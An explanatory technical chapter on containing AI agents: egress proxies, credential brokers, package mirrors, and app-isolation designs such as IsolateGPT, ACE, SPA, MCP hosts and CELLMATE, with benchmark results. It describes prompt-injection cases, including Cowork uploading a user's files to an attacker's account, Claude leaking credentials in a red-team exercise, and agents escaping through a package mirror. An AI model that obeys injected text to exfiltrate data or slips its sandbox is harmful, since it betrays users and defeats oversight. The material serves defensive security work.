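Nearly all web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. A program requests a tunnel to a host from the proxy, then sends encrypted data through it. The proxy can detect the host, the port and the amount of data, but it can't read the path (the page or function requested), the method (whether the request reads or changes something), the account or the content. Codex, for example, has a mode that allows only methods meant for reading, but Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that the tunnel hides the method unless the proxy decrypts the traffic.

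The filter also relies on the host name the program supplies, which may not be the site the program reaches. In *domain fronting*, a program requests an approved host, then uses the encrypted part of the request to reach a different site behind the same provider. Docker warns that this may get past its filter and describes the weakness as inherent to proxying encrypted traffic.

To read encrypted requests, a proxy has to *terminate* TLS. It presents its own certificate to the program, decrypts the request, checks it, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. Programs in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificates, which takes some work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes having to install the certificate separately for the operating system and for particular programming languages, and then configure the common package managers to use it.

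In return, the policy can be much more precise. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model with reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that checks each request inside the tunnel. Each policy is an ordered list of rules that allow or deny requests by host, path and method, and the last rule denies everything else.

A proxy like this handles every request in readable form, which makes it a valuable target, and it is often custom code. Anthropic's own allowlist proxy was the part that failed in Cowork. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, the company also fixed a flaw in March 2026 that could bypass Claude Code's sandbox restrictions, but did not mention the fix in the release notes.

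### An approved destination and the wrong account

The failure in Cowork became public in January 2026, two days after the product's launch. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connects a folder of confidential property files and then gives Claude a document from the internet. The document contains hidden instructions and the attacker's *API key*, a code that identifies a customer account at Anthropic. Claude follows the instructions and uploads a file from the folder to the attacker's account without needing anyone's approval.

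Cowork's virtual machine blocked almost every outside destination, but it had to allow Anthropic's servers because the product can't work without them. Those servers also accept file uploads from any customer with a valid key. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the approved list. Anthropic says the sandbox worked perfectly and the data still got out. PromptArmor used a small model, Claude Haiku, for this demonstration, but it also got the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records by the same route. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the underlying flaw in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed.

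Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that decrypts requests to Anthropic's servers and passes only those that carry the session's own token, so a request with anyone else's key fails. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because an upload from a hijacked Cowork session can't be distinguished on its servers from any other customer's upload. That reasoning makes sense, but the proxy is presumably easier to attack there than on the host if the agent's code gains administrator rights in the virtual machine.

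Anthropic concludes that an allowlist entry is best understood as a *capability grant*. It lets the agent use every function the destination offers, under any account the agent can use. For example, a developer who allows all of GitHub so that an agent can read one issue has also allowed it to create public repositories and post in strangers' projects. If the issue contains an attacker's GitHub token, the agent can do these things from the attacker's account, where the developer may never notice.

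Ready-made allowlists look permissive in this light, because many of the services they include let anyone open an account and store data. OpenAI's preset for common dependencies has about 70 domains, including GitHub, GitLab, Google and Microsoft Azure. *Permission Denied* adapted its list of 205 domains from the default for Claude Code on the web.

Allowlists are still worth having. OpenAI describes a GitHub issue containing a fake bug report, whose script for reproducing the bug actually sends the latest code change to an outside website. Even a long allowlist blocks this if it doesn't include that website. OpenAI also lets users limit the agent to HTTP methods meant for reading, which blocks ordinary uploads. A read request can still carry data in its URL, but the attacker then needs a way to see that URL at the receiving end.

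### When the user's own prompt asks for the theft

In the February 2026 red-team exercise, Claude sent the employee's Amazon credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The model-level defences had nothing to detect because the request came from the user, and Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would also have sent them. An allowlist would have stopped the credentials from reaching that address.

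Afterwards the team shared the prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat, until someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. An agent could now come across the text as ordinary data instead of receiving it as a user's request. The team added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

Blocking either the read or the outgoing request would have stopped the theft, but Claude Code's defaults guarantee neither. The sandbox is off by default. Even when it is on, the credentials file stays readable, and Claude Code by default asks the user when a command tries to contact a new host. In this exercise, the user had just pasted in the prompt and was expecting set-up steps. A strict allowlist setting blocks the connection without asking. The sandbox's allowlist doesn't apply to Claude Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages, which needs its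 own permission rules.

### Using a credential without reading it

A more thorough defence is to have no credential in the sandbox for anyone to steal. When the task needs one, a *broker* can use it on the agent's behalf:

1. The developer stores the secret outside the sandbox, for example in the operating system's keychain.
2. The agent's code sends a request with no credential in it, or with a meaningless placeholder.
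3. The broker, usually part of the proxy, checks the request against the policy.
4. If the policy allows the request, the broker adds the real credential and forwards it.
5. The broker passes the service's response back to the agent.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement for agents in healthcare. An audit had found keys scattered across shell settings, project files and configuration files that any user could read. The new design puts all the keys in a separate container beside each agent's container. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the broker, within its limits on destinations, request rates and message sizes, but never gets the keys.

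Claude Code can do something similar, which Anthropic calls *masking*. Sandboxed commands get a placeholder instead of the real token, and the proxy swaps in the token on requests to hosts that the developer has named. It is safer to name the hosts, because otherwise the proxy swaps in the token on requests to any host on the allowlist. Masking requires the proxy to decrypt traffic. If it doesn't, the service receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the token does not leak.

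Credentials are harder to broker when a program uses them to sign requests instead of sending them. A program that calls Amazon's cloud, for example, uses its secret key to compute a signature over the request, and a placeholder key would produce the wrong signature. Claude Code's proxy therefore signs the request again with the real key. It can't do this for some requests, including streaming uploads, and those fail.

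Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested their own company's broker from inside its sandbox. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it had no credential. They searched for credentials in environment variables, in files, and in the replies of three outside services that return whatever they receive, and found none. All 16 of their security checks passed. One connection to another service failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request, but this did not expose the key. The test was small and run by the product's makers, but it covered the obvious places for a leak.

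An agent can still use a credential it can't read. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding the broker, on a scale that went up to 25. The score for sending a credential to the wrong site fell from 20 to 4, while the score for a connection with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgments, but the second threat clearly remains, because a hijacked agent can ask the broker to delete a repository if the token allows it.

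The token should therefore grant as few rights as possible for as short a time as possible. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a broker exchanges a person's login for a short-lived token that has fewer rights and works only for one particular agent, so a thief can't use a copy elsewhere. If that agent hands work to another, the broker can issue a narrower token but never a wider one. Four attacks that succeeded on an ordinary agent system all failed against this broker. The paper tests its own broker, which is about 160 lines of code, so the result is better evidence for the idea than for any finished product.

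Cowork follows the same principle by keeping the user's credentials in the host's keychain and giving the virtual machine a session token with reduced rights. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own login. However, a single request can do damage before anyone notices a problem and revokes the token.

### Installing packages

Package installation is the hard case for all these rules because a coding agent often can't build or test a project without downloading strangers' code.

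The simplest approach is to allowlist the public registries that distribute packages, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. But anyone with an account can also publish there, so an agent given an attacker's publishing token could send data out through a registry, much as the attacker's API key made possible in Cowork. A decrypting proxy can prevent this by allowing only downloads. That restriction doesn't stop malicious packages, and even safe ones can be a problem in training. *Avalon-M1* warns that registries are "routes to the fix too", since an agent can download a version in which someone has already fixed the bug it is supposed to fix. It recommends writing the policy for the task as well as the host.

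A mirror is an internal server that holds copies of packages. The sandbox contacts only the mirror, whose owner can filter the packages it offers. The system described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* can send package requests to a mirror or to a fixed snapshot of a registry, and it logs which packages each sandbox requests. Mirrors are also a weak point, because they are large programs with many functions and often have the internet access that the sandbox lacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped to the internet through a flaw in such a mirror. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rule about destinations couldn't have prevented this, because the mirror was a permitted destination. OpenAI had already removed a credential shared by its sandboxes and limited the kinds of request the mirror accepted, and it has since begun to isolate or replace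 such services.

Jason Keirstead, the technology chief of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving agents a package mirror is "entirely unnecessary". He would have the agent ask a person, or another agent outside the sandbox, to put the packages it needs in a read-only location. This removes the sandbox's network connection completely. However, someone has to vet the packages, and an agent that needs a new one overnight may have to wait. Vetting can also miss malicious code, which would then run inside the sandbox but could not send data out without a network.

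For most projects, Keirstead's approach is easier than it sounds, because the project already lists the packages it needs. The developer can install them during set-up, make them read-only, and turn the network off before the agent starts. Codex's cloud version works roughly this way by default. When the sandboxes in *Avalon-M1* switch from the set-up policy to the agent's, the proxy first closes every connection opened under the old one. Secrets should stay out of the set-up phase too, since installation scripts run with the network on. A mirror makes sense when the agent has to choose new packages as it works. Direct access to an open registry is reasonable only if the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing.

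### An egress policy for the GitHub task

The agent already has a local copy of the code, so it needs the network only to read one issue and post one comment. GitHub has a separate address for programs, `api.github.com`, where each function has its own path. If the repository is `acme/shop` and the issue is number 212, the policy can be four lines:

```
allow  GET   api.github.com  /repos/acme/shop/issues/212
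allow  GET   api.github.com  /repos/acme/shop/issues/212/comments
allow  POST  api.github.com  /repos/acme/shop/issues/212/comments
deny   everything else
```

A GET request reads data, and a POST request adds something new. The task needs one comment, so the proxy should allow one small POST and refuse any more. It should also discard any credential that the agent's code supplies and add the developer's token itself, so that the agent can't use a token an attacker has put in the issue.

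GitHub lets users create a token that covers one repository, applies only to issues, and expires on a date they choose. On its own, that token would let the agent close every issue in the repository, so the path rules are also necessary. If the path rules contain a mistake, the token still doesn't give the agent access to the private repositories.

Claude Code's built-in proxy can enforce only part of this. It can limit commands to `api.github.com`, refuse other hosts without asking, and mask the token, but it doesn't check paths or methods, even when it decrypts traffic. To check those, the developer has to run a separate proxy. That proxy must also enforce an allowlist and check for local addresses, because Claude Code doesn't apply its own versions of these checks to traffic sent through a separate proxy. The developer must also route both kinds of proxy traffic through the separate proxy,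 or commands could use the built-in one to avoid the new rules.

If the developer also wants the bug fixed, they can install the packages during set-up and leave the four lines as they are. They then review the change and upload it from outside the sandbox.

These rules cover the shell but not the logged-in browser, whose requests need their own rules. Through the shell, a fully hijacked agent could still post one comment under the developer's name, containing anything the agent can read. The file policy limits what it can read to the source code and documentation of a public repository, plus the developer's unpublished changes.

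## Separating third-party apps from one another: IsolateGPT

The file and network rules described so far treat an agent and its tools as one unit. But an agent may use an email app, a cloud drive and a travel service from different companies, and each adds text to the model's *context window*, the text the model uses to choose its next action. File and network rules don't divide the context window, so text from one app can change how the model uses another.

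Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the problem in *IsolateGPT* with two ride-hailing apps they built, Metro Hail and Quick Ride. Each app consists mainly of a plain-language description of what it does and the web addresses through which the model can use it. The user wants the cheaper ride, so the model compares fares from both apps. But Quick Ride also supplies an instruction to add $10 to Metro Hail's fare. In an ordinary system, the model followed the instruction and the user saw an inflated price for Metro Hail. Quick Ride could do this without access to Metro Hail's code or servers because both apps shared a context window.

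Apps can also interfere with each other by accident. Wu and colleagues installed a fiction-writing app, whose description required imagination, alongside a symptom checker, whose description required facts. When the user reported fatigue and persistent pain, the model applied both descriptions and replied with a mix of fairy tale and diagnosis. In another test, the user told a medical booking app about recent heart surgery. The model later passed this on to a flight-booking app, whose description included a request for any personal information already on record.

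### The hub and the spokes

IsolateGPT gives each app its own model and its own context window. The idea comes from web browsers and phones, which keep websites or apps apart and let them communicate only through channels the system controls.

Each app runs in its own *spoke*, along with a separate instance of the language model, a memory of the user's conversations with that app, and an *operator*. The operator follows fixed steps and doesn't use a language model, so instructions hidden in a message have no effect on it. The spokes run as separate processes with filtered system calls, and each app can contact only its own internet domain.

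The *hub* connects the user to the spokes. It has three parts:

- *The operator* receives the user's requests, starts spokes and carries every message between them. Like the operators in the spokes, it is a rule-based program.
- *The planner* is a language model that picks the apps for a request. It reads the request, the earlier conversation and the descriptions of the available apps.
- *The memory* holds a record of the user's conversations across all apps, and supplies the data that a spoke needs for its task.

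IsolateGPT has a protocol for messages between spokes, because the user would lose much of the benefit of having several apps if the spokes could never exchange anything. Only operators can send or receive these messages, and every message goes through the hub.

For the ride comparison, the apps don't need to communicate. Metro Hail and Quick Ride each report a fare from its own spoke, and a third spoke with no app in it compares the two. Quick Ride's instruction stayed in Quick Ride's spoke, and the user saw the correct fares.

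### Emailing a file from a cloud drive

Some tasks do need two apps to work together. Suppose the user asks the system to email a colleague the annual report, which is on a cloud drive. IsolateGPT handles the request like this:

1. The hub's operator passes the request to the planner. The planner names the email app as the primary app and the drive as a secondary app that may have to help.
2. The operator retrieves any relevant data from the hub's memory, such as the colleague's address. With the user's consent, it starts the email spoke and gives it the request and the data.
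3. The email spoke's model makes its own plan. It has a list of functions that apps can offer, but the list doesn't reveal which apps the user has installed. The model determines that it needs a function for fetching files.
4. The email spoke's operator requests that function from the hub. The hub compares the request with its original plan, which includes the drive, and asks the user for consent. If the plan didn't include the drive, the dialog would carry a warning.
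5. The hub replies with the required format for the request, the format of the response, and a temporary identifier for the drive's spoke. The identifier hides the drive app's name and prevents an app from inventing a collaboration that the hub never set up.
6. The email spoke's model fills in the request with the name of the file. After the user consents again, the hub sends it to the drive's spoke, where the operator checks the format before the model sees the message.
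7. The drive's spoke fetches the file and returns it in the agreed format. The user consents once more, the hub delivers the response, and the email spoke's operator checks it.
8. The email spoke attaches the file. Because nobody can unsend an email, the user has to confirm before it goes out. The result then returns to the user through the hub.

The user may have to give consent at five or more points. To reduce these requests, IsolateGPT lets the user give consent once, for a session, or permanently. Permanent consent never covers irreversible actions such as sending an email or making a purchase.

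Wu and colleagues also tested an attack on this exchange. Using existing connectors for Gmail and Google Drive, they put an email in the inbox telling the model to send the attacker a sensitive document from the drive, then delete both the attacker's email and the one that carried the document. In the ordinary system, every step worked. In IsolateGPT, the email app's model could not get the document without a permission dialog, and the attack failed when the user refused. If the user had permanently allowed the two apps to work together, the only remaining chance to notice the attack would have been the confirmation before sending.

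### Attacks that succeed and attacks that reach the user

Wu and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in 2024 and presented it at NDSS, a security conference, in 2025. They tested with GPT-4, so the absolute numbers come from a model that is now several generations old.

The IsolateGPT paper compares its system with VanillaGPT, a baseline built with the same features but running all the apps in one context. The evaluation uses 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, a public benchmark, and adds 544 that try to steal data from the system's own memory. The first three rows of this table combine the paper's finer categories.

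| Aim of the attack | Attacks | Succeeded in VanillaGPT | Triggered a permission dialog in IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make another app do harm | 510 | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| Steal another app's data | 544 | 34.4% | 15.2% |
| Steal data from the system's memory | 544 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| All | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

The two percentages in the last row count different events, so they don't measure a drop in successful attacks from 20.2% to 7.6%. The 20.2% is the share of attacks that did their damage, while the 7.6% is the share that got far enough to need the user's permission. How many of those succeed depends on the user, ranging from none if the user always refuses to up to 7.6% of all attacks if the user always clicks "allow". The paper didn't test how reliably people refuse.

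Every one of those dialogs included a warning that the request was unexpected. These requests were easy to flag because each InjecAgent test starts with a request for one app, so a call to any other app conflicts with the hub's plan. The email task is harder because the plan already includes the drive. A request for the wrong file would presumably arrive without a warning, and the user would have to spot the file name. Wu and colleagues also didn't measure how often the warning appears on legitimate requests, which matters because people soon learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong.

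The low rates of theft from the system's memory are also weak evidence because, as Wu and colleagues explain, the benchmark's attacks request data under labels that the memory may not use.

Isolation barely changed how well the system performed. On 103 benchmark queries, IsolateGPT and VanillaGPT both got every answer right when the task needed one app or several independent apps, and both scored 0.95 when apps had to collaborate. On tasks without apps, IsolateGPT scored 0.70 and VanillaGPT 0.71 for similarity to the expected text. Some of the benchmark tasks were very simple, such as typing out words using 26 apps, one for each letter of the alphabet.

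IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer than VanillaGPT on 75.73% of the queries, which is 78 of the 103. That headline figure flatters it a little, because 42 of the queries used no apps and so had little use for isolation. The average times in seconds show where the delay falls:

| Type of query | VanillaGPT | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No apps | 19.5 | 21.4 |
| One app | 32.0 | 39.2 |
| Several independent apps | 30.3 | 65.3 |
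| Several collaborating apps | 24.7 | 49.3 |

Queries that involved several apps took roughly twice as long, mostly because each spoke had to make its own plan. These figures don't include the time a person would spend answering permission dialogs, since the tests granted every permission automatically. But the tests also started each spoke from scratch, and a system in regular use could save time by keeping its spokes running. In a sample of a tenth of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run. This ratio is a better guide than the actual amounts, since models have become much cheaper.

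### What separating the apps leaves open

IsolateGPT doesn't try to prevent an attack that stays within a single app. If a malicious email takes over the email app's model, IsolateGPT keeps the attacker away from the drive, but the attacker still controls an app that can read and write the user's email. Similarly, an attacker could steal private code through GitHub's official connector alone, because it supplied the whole lethal trifecta. IsolateGPT might ask the user to confirm the pull request as an irreversible action, but it would put no boundary between the public issue and the private code.

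Boundaries should therefore depend on the data an app can reach as well as who made it. The developer in the GitHub example would be better off with two GitHub spokes, one with a token for the public repository and one with a token for the private ones.

The design also relies on the hub. Wu and colleagues assume that an app store has reviewed the app descriptions the planner reads. If a malicious description gets through, it enters the context of the model that chooses among all the apps.

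The third gap is free text. IsolateGPT requires apps to declare the type of data in each message, and an operator can automatically check dates and whole numbers. Wu and colleagues would also let it check web addresses automatically, which seems too permissive because a web address can carry stolen data. They know of no reliable automatic check for ordinary text, so the user has to read those messages.

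Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) argue in *Confused ChatGPT* that better engineering can't fully solve this. On a phone, a message between apps has a fixed structure, so the operating system can check the sender, the recipient and the permission without interpreting the content. With free text, checking for a hidden instruction requires understanding the content, and the only software that can do that is another language model, which may follow the instruction itself. For example, a hotel app might return a list of hotels in Osaka with a remark that the user prefers Osaka for all future searches. The remark could be a helpful note or an attack, and no fixed rule can block the attack without also blocking the helpful note.

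### Plans that app text cannot change

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) showed in *ACE* that malicious apps could still distort IsolateGPT's plans and results through their descriptions and outputs, and they designed a system to block both routes. They object that IsolateGPT's model reads one app's output before planning the next step, so the output can affect the plan. They say this model is in the hub, while Wu and colleagues describe an empty spoke that combines the results of independent apps. In either version, one context window holds text from rival apps.

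ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, makes the whole plan before any app runs:

1. *Abstract.* A model writes the plan from the user's request alone. It doesn't know which apps the user has installed, so their descriptions can't influence it. To summarise a document, for instance, it invents two *abstract apps*, a document loader and a text summariser, and writes a short program that connects them.
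2. *Concrete.* A second model matches each abstract app to an installed one. It judges every possible pair separately, so nothing in one app's description can count against a rival. When one workable combination needs strictly fewer privileges than another, ACE prefers it. It then checks where the data would go. If the plan would send bank details to an email app with clearance only for personal data, ACE rejects it.
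3. *Execute.* Each app runs in its own container. A trusted program passes values between the apps and checks that each has the expected type.

In ACE, app outputs never enter a model's prompt, so an instruction from Quick Ride to raise Metro Hail's fare would never reach a model that could follow it. ACE also doesn't need a model to screen free text. Quick Ride could still report a false fare for itself.

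ACE blocked all 1,054 InjecAgent attacks with every model that Li and colleagues tried. This is unsurprising, since the protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. ACE completed 75.2% of the user's tasks with the best pair of models and 47.2% with GPT-4o for both planning steps. Most of the best pair's failures occurred when ACE had to match an abstract app to a real one.

The user also has to label how sensitive each source of data is, and ACE won't detect a leak from a mislabelled source. ACE handles one request at a time, with no memory of earlier ones. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, groups IsolateGPT with CaMeL and other defences that work outside the model, and lists reduced flexibility as their shared drawback. A plan that untrusted data can't change doesn't work for a task whose next step depends on that data. An agent investigating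 a bug, for example, often can't choose which file to open until it has read the bug report.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends this approach to agents that remember earlier requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for the details of an invoice on Monday, then on Tuesday asks the agent to pay it. If the planner reads the stored invoice on Tuesday, instructions hidden in it get a second chance to change the plan. SPA therefore shows the planner only a short description of each stored result and retrieves the value when the plan runs.

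Hiding the stored values from the planner reduced task completion only slightly. Girrens and Wang adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, messaging, travel and banking, so that each task took several requests. SPA completed 62.5% of these tasks, compared with 65.9% when the planner could see the values.

Hiding the installed tools from the planner, as ACE does, cut SPA's task completion on the original benchmark from 53.0% to 14.1%. Without the list, the planner had to invent abstract tools, and about 75% of those runs failed because SPA couldn't match the abstract tools to real ones. Girrens and Wang used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, so a stronger one might do much better. Their attacks came through the tools' outputs, so the test couldn't show any benefit from hiding the tools' descriptions.

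When the planner could see the tools and there were no further checks, only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded. A developer who has vetted the tools should probably let the planner read their descriptions but not their outputs. The choice is harder for tools from strangers, because ACE's stronger protection may leave the agent unable to do most of its work.

### Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol

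Claude Code and Cowork use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Each app runs as an MCP *server*, and the program that contains the agent, called the *host*, has a separate connection to each server. This arrangement resembles a hub with spokes, but the servers don't get their own models.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol specification, *Architecture* (2026), lists as a design principle that servers shouldn't be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" one another. It makes the host responsible for enforcing this and for combining the context from all the connections. Servers therefore can't read each other's data directly, but their descriptions and results can still end up in the same model's context window. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, confirms that the protocol doesn't isolate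 servers by default. A server's own checks can't make up for the missing isolation because, as *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) points out, a server may check each tool correctly and still permit unsafe behaviour when tools exchange files, parameters or conversation.

In practice, isolation depends on the host, and many hosts do little to enforce it. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) used a language model to classify 1,723 open-source hosts on GitHub. They found that 77.2% let users switch servers or tools on and off, but only 37.2% require approval before a tool runs. In most of the others, the model can call any enabled tool without asking the user.

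ChatGPT's third-party apps, which also run as MCP servers, use the same design on a large scale. OpenAI's directory listed 888 apps in May 2026. All the apps in a chat share its context, and Wang and colleagues found that one connected app could steer how ChatGPT's models used another. They say the sharing is deliberate, because it also lets a user plan a trip with a flight app and a calendar in one conversation. In their proposed replacement, which closely resembles IsolateGPT, each app would get a fresh context containing a summary of what the user wants, and the main model would inspect the result before using it. They expect this to reduce the risk but not remove it, for the reasons they give about free text.

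Several measures that people describe as isolation don't protect the context window. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced an extension for apps with visual interfaces, which the host displays in a sandboxed frame. The frame restricts the interface's code, but the app can send text to the model outside the frame. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every server in a container or virtual machine, with an egress allowlist and none of the host's credentials. This is still worth doing because it limits the damage if an attacker takes over a server. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes an extension to control which servers a host admits, but text from admitted servers can still mix in the context window.

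Stricter separation of the data itself stops more attacks but also prevents agents from completing some tasks. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) compares levels of isolation between MCP servers. When the user had to approve each flow of data from one server to another, 31.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 87.4% of its tasks. When no data could flow between servers, 8.7% of attacks succeeded, but task completion fell to 61.8%. Even harmless tasks can need data to flow between servers, such as reading a settings file through one and then querying a database through another.

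Getting IsolateGPT's kind of separation with MCP tools therefore requires building it into the host or using several agents. Suppose the developer with the GitHub issue also wants to know whether any customers have reported the same bug in the company's private chat service. One agent, with no connection to the chat service, can read the public issue and return only an error code in a fixed format. An ordinary program checks the format and passes the code to a second agent, which can search the chat but never sees the issue. An attacker who writes in the issue could still choose which code the second agent looks up, but couldn't give it instructions. The search results go to the developer, who decides whether to include any of them in the public reply.

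## Restricting what a browser agent can do on websites: CELLMATE

A policy for a coding agent can refer to a file path, a host or a function of an app, because its tools act on them. A browser agent mostly clicks, types and scrolls. A rule about a point on the screen can't express "never delete an email", because the same point may hold a different button on the next page.

Security researchers call this mismatch the *semantic gap*. People think of a policy in terms of emails and purchases, while the agent's software works with coordinates and keystrokes.

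Blocking one action isn't enough if the agent can get the same result another way. In response to the attack that stole a user's email address from Hacker News, Meng and colleagues blocked Browser Use, a browser agent, from navigating directly to the site, but it could still search for Hacker News on DuckDuckGo and click the result. The rule lacked what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls *complete mediation*, a check on every way of performing an operation. Checking the button before each click can also fail, because a hostile page can swap the button after the check.

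CELLMATE avoids these problems by checking the HTTP requests that the browser sends to websites. On GitLab, a code-hosting site like GitHub, adding a login key to an account sends a POST request to `gitlab.com/-/user_settings/ssh_keys`. A rule about that request applies however the agent triggers it. An egress proxy can apply similar rules, but CELLMATE runs inside the browser, so it doesn't have to decrypt traffic and can also read values from the page.

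### Naming the actions on a website

A large site has hundreds of addresses, and few are as easy to interpret as that one. CELLMATE therefore relies on an *agent sitemap*, a file that lists a website's security-relevant requests and gives each one a name and a plain-language description. An entry identifies a request by its method, its address and, where necessary, its contents. It can also list values that a policy may need, such as the price of an order, and specify where to find them.

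Policies then refer to the named actions. A policy can allow an action, deny it, or allow it on a condition. Part of the Amazon example in the CELLMATE paper looks like this:

| Request | Named action | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| GET `amazon.com/gp/cart/view.html` | ViewCart | Allow |
| POST `amazon.com/cart` | UpdateCart | Allow |
| POST `amazon.com/checkout/p/…/place-order` | PlaceOrder | Allow if the total is at most a set amount |

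Meng and colleagues want each website's developers to write its sitemap and publish it at a standard address on the site. They compare the work to writing documentation for an API. For their tests, they wrote a GitLab sitemap by hand, covering 51 functions. They could do this fairly systematically because GitLab's public source code links each address to the code behind it.

The policies can come from the site's developers, a company's administrators or trusted outsiders. Meng and colleagues give the example of EasyList, the filter list that many ad blockers use. Whoever writes the policies must make sure they can be ranked by how much they permit. For example, a shop might offer only two policies for viewing the cart, one that also allows changing it and one that also allows cancelling orders. Neither permits less than the other, so a user who only wants to view the cart would have no least-privileged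 choice.

### Choosing policies for a task

Few users would write rules like these themselves, so CELLMATE has a language model choose from the ready-made ones:

1. The user enters a task, such as "Add a coffee maker to my Amazon cart and check out if the total is under $50."
2. The model reads the task and lists the websites it names. Here, that is only Amazon.
3. For each website, the model reads the task and the available policies, then picks the smallest set that is enough. It also fills in any values, such as the $50 maximum.
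4. CELLMATE combines the chosen policies and shows the user their names, descriptions and values. The user can change them before confirming.
5. A Chrome extension applies the result to every request from the agent's browser session. The permissions then stay fixed unless the user changes them.

The model that chooses the policies never reads a web page, so instructions hidden in a product review can't influence its choice. If the user had asked only to check out the cart, the model should have left out UpdateCart, and the agent then couldn't have added anything to the cart. If the user had asked to "buy a coffee maker" without naming a shop, CELLMATE would have granted no access.

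The agent can contact other websites only if they are on a list of allowed outside hosts. Each site's developers supply this list because sites load images and scripts from other hosts. The list in the Amazon example includes every address under one of Amazon's advertising domains. These entries permit whole hosts and have the same weaknesses as any other egress allowlist.

### Enforcing a $50 limit

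The request that places an Amazon order doesn't contain the total, which appears only on the checkout page. The extension therefore adds a small script to that page to find and report the total, which the extension saves. When the agent clicks the order button, Chrome closes the checkout page before it sends the order, so the extension has to use the saved total. It matches the request to PlaceOrder, compares the total with 50, and allows or blocks the request.

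The sitemap entry in the paper finds the total by its position as the fourth line of the order summary. If Amazon added a line for a gift card, the fourth line could hold a different number. Meng and colleagues recommend that developers attach a permanent label to the total so that the entry still works after a redesign.

Even a correct limit on each order doesn't limit total spending, because the agent can place one $49 order after another. To prevent this, CELLMATE can count the requests that match an action and make the count available to the policy. With a limit of *L* dollars per order and at most *n* orders, the agent can spend at most *nL* dollars. The user in this example wants one coffee maker, so the policy should allow one order of up to $50. The counter records requests rather than completed purchases, so an order that fails because of an expired card would presumably still count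 toward the limit.

The saved total can also be out of date. Suppose the cart holds one $40 coffee maker, and the agent changes the quantity to three and immediately orders. If the page hasn't updated yet, the extension compares $40 with the limit while Amazon charges $120. Making each action wait until the previous one has taken full effect would prevent this. Amazon disables its checkout button while it recalculates the total, but other sites may not. As a stopgap, Meng and colleagues put a small program between the agent and the browser that slows down rapid changes. This makes a stale total less likely, but a slow enough page could still cause one.

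### How often models choose the right policies

Meng and colleagues tested three models on 209 tasks from shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. Two researchers independently labelled the smallest set of policies for each task, then settled their disagreements. A smaller group of tasks also required the model to fill in values such as a maximum price. The last two rows count only answers with both the right policies and the right values.

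| Test | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, shopping | 149 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Policies, travel | 36 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Policies, code hosting | 24 | 95.8% | 100% | 95.8% |
| Policies and values, shopping | 32 | 84.4% | 81.3% | 96.9% |
| Policies and values, travel | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.5 chose the wrong policies for two of the 209 tasks, and newer models probably do at least as well. But the researchers rewrote the tasks to name their websites naturally and include realistic constraints, so the scores apply to carefully worded requests.

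Some mistakes are more serious than others. In a task to create and then rename a list on the shopping site Shein, a model left out the permission to rename, so the agent would have failed safely. In another task, the user wanted a sofa under $300 on a wishlist, but the model chose a policy for adding items to the shopping cart, which grants access the user never requested. A user who reads the confirmation dialog could notice the wrong policy.

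A separate test measured how well the models chose the websites for a task. On tasks that named one, two or three sites, they were right at least 99% of the time, though GPT-5.1 missed 14 of the 205 tasks with a single site. The models sometimes guessed a site when they should have chosen none. For example, when asked to post a question on the product page for a Sony television, they often chose Sony's website.

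### WASP and the scripted attacks

To test a defence against prompt injection, researchers need attacks that succeed when the defence is absent. For browser agents, the obvious source was *WASP*, a benchmark by Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025). It runs working copies of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum on an isolated server. The attacker can post issues or comments, as any user of those sites could, but can't alter the rest of the page. The benchmark has 21 attacker goals, 12 of them on GitLab, and they include deleting a project and giving the attacker write access to the code.

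Agents began to follow the injected instructions in 16–86% of the tests, depending on the agent, but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0–17% because they weren't capable enough to finish the attack. Their lack of capability is poor protection to rely on, as the models date from early 2025 or before and agents have become far more capable since. It also makes WASP a weak test of a sandbox, because if 97 of 100 attacks fail without one, only the other three can show whether it works.

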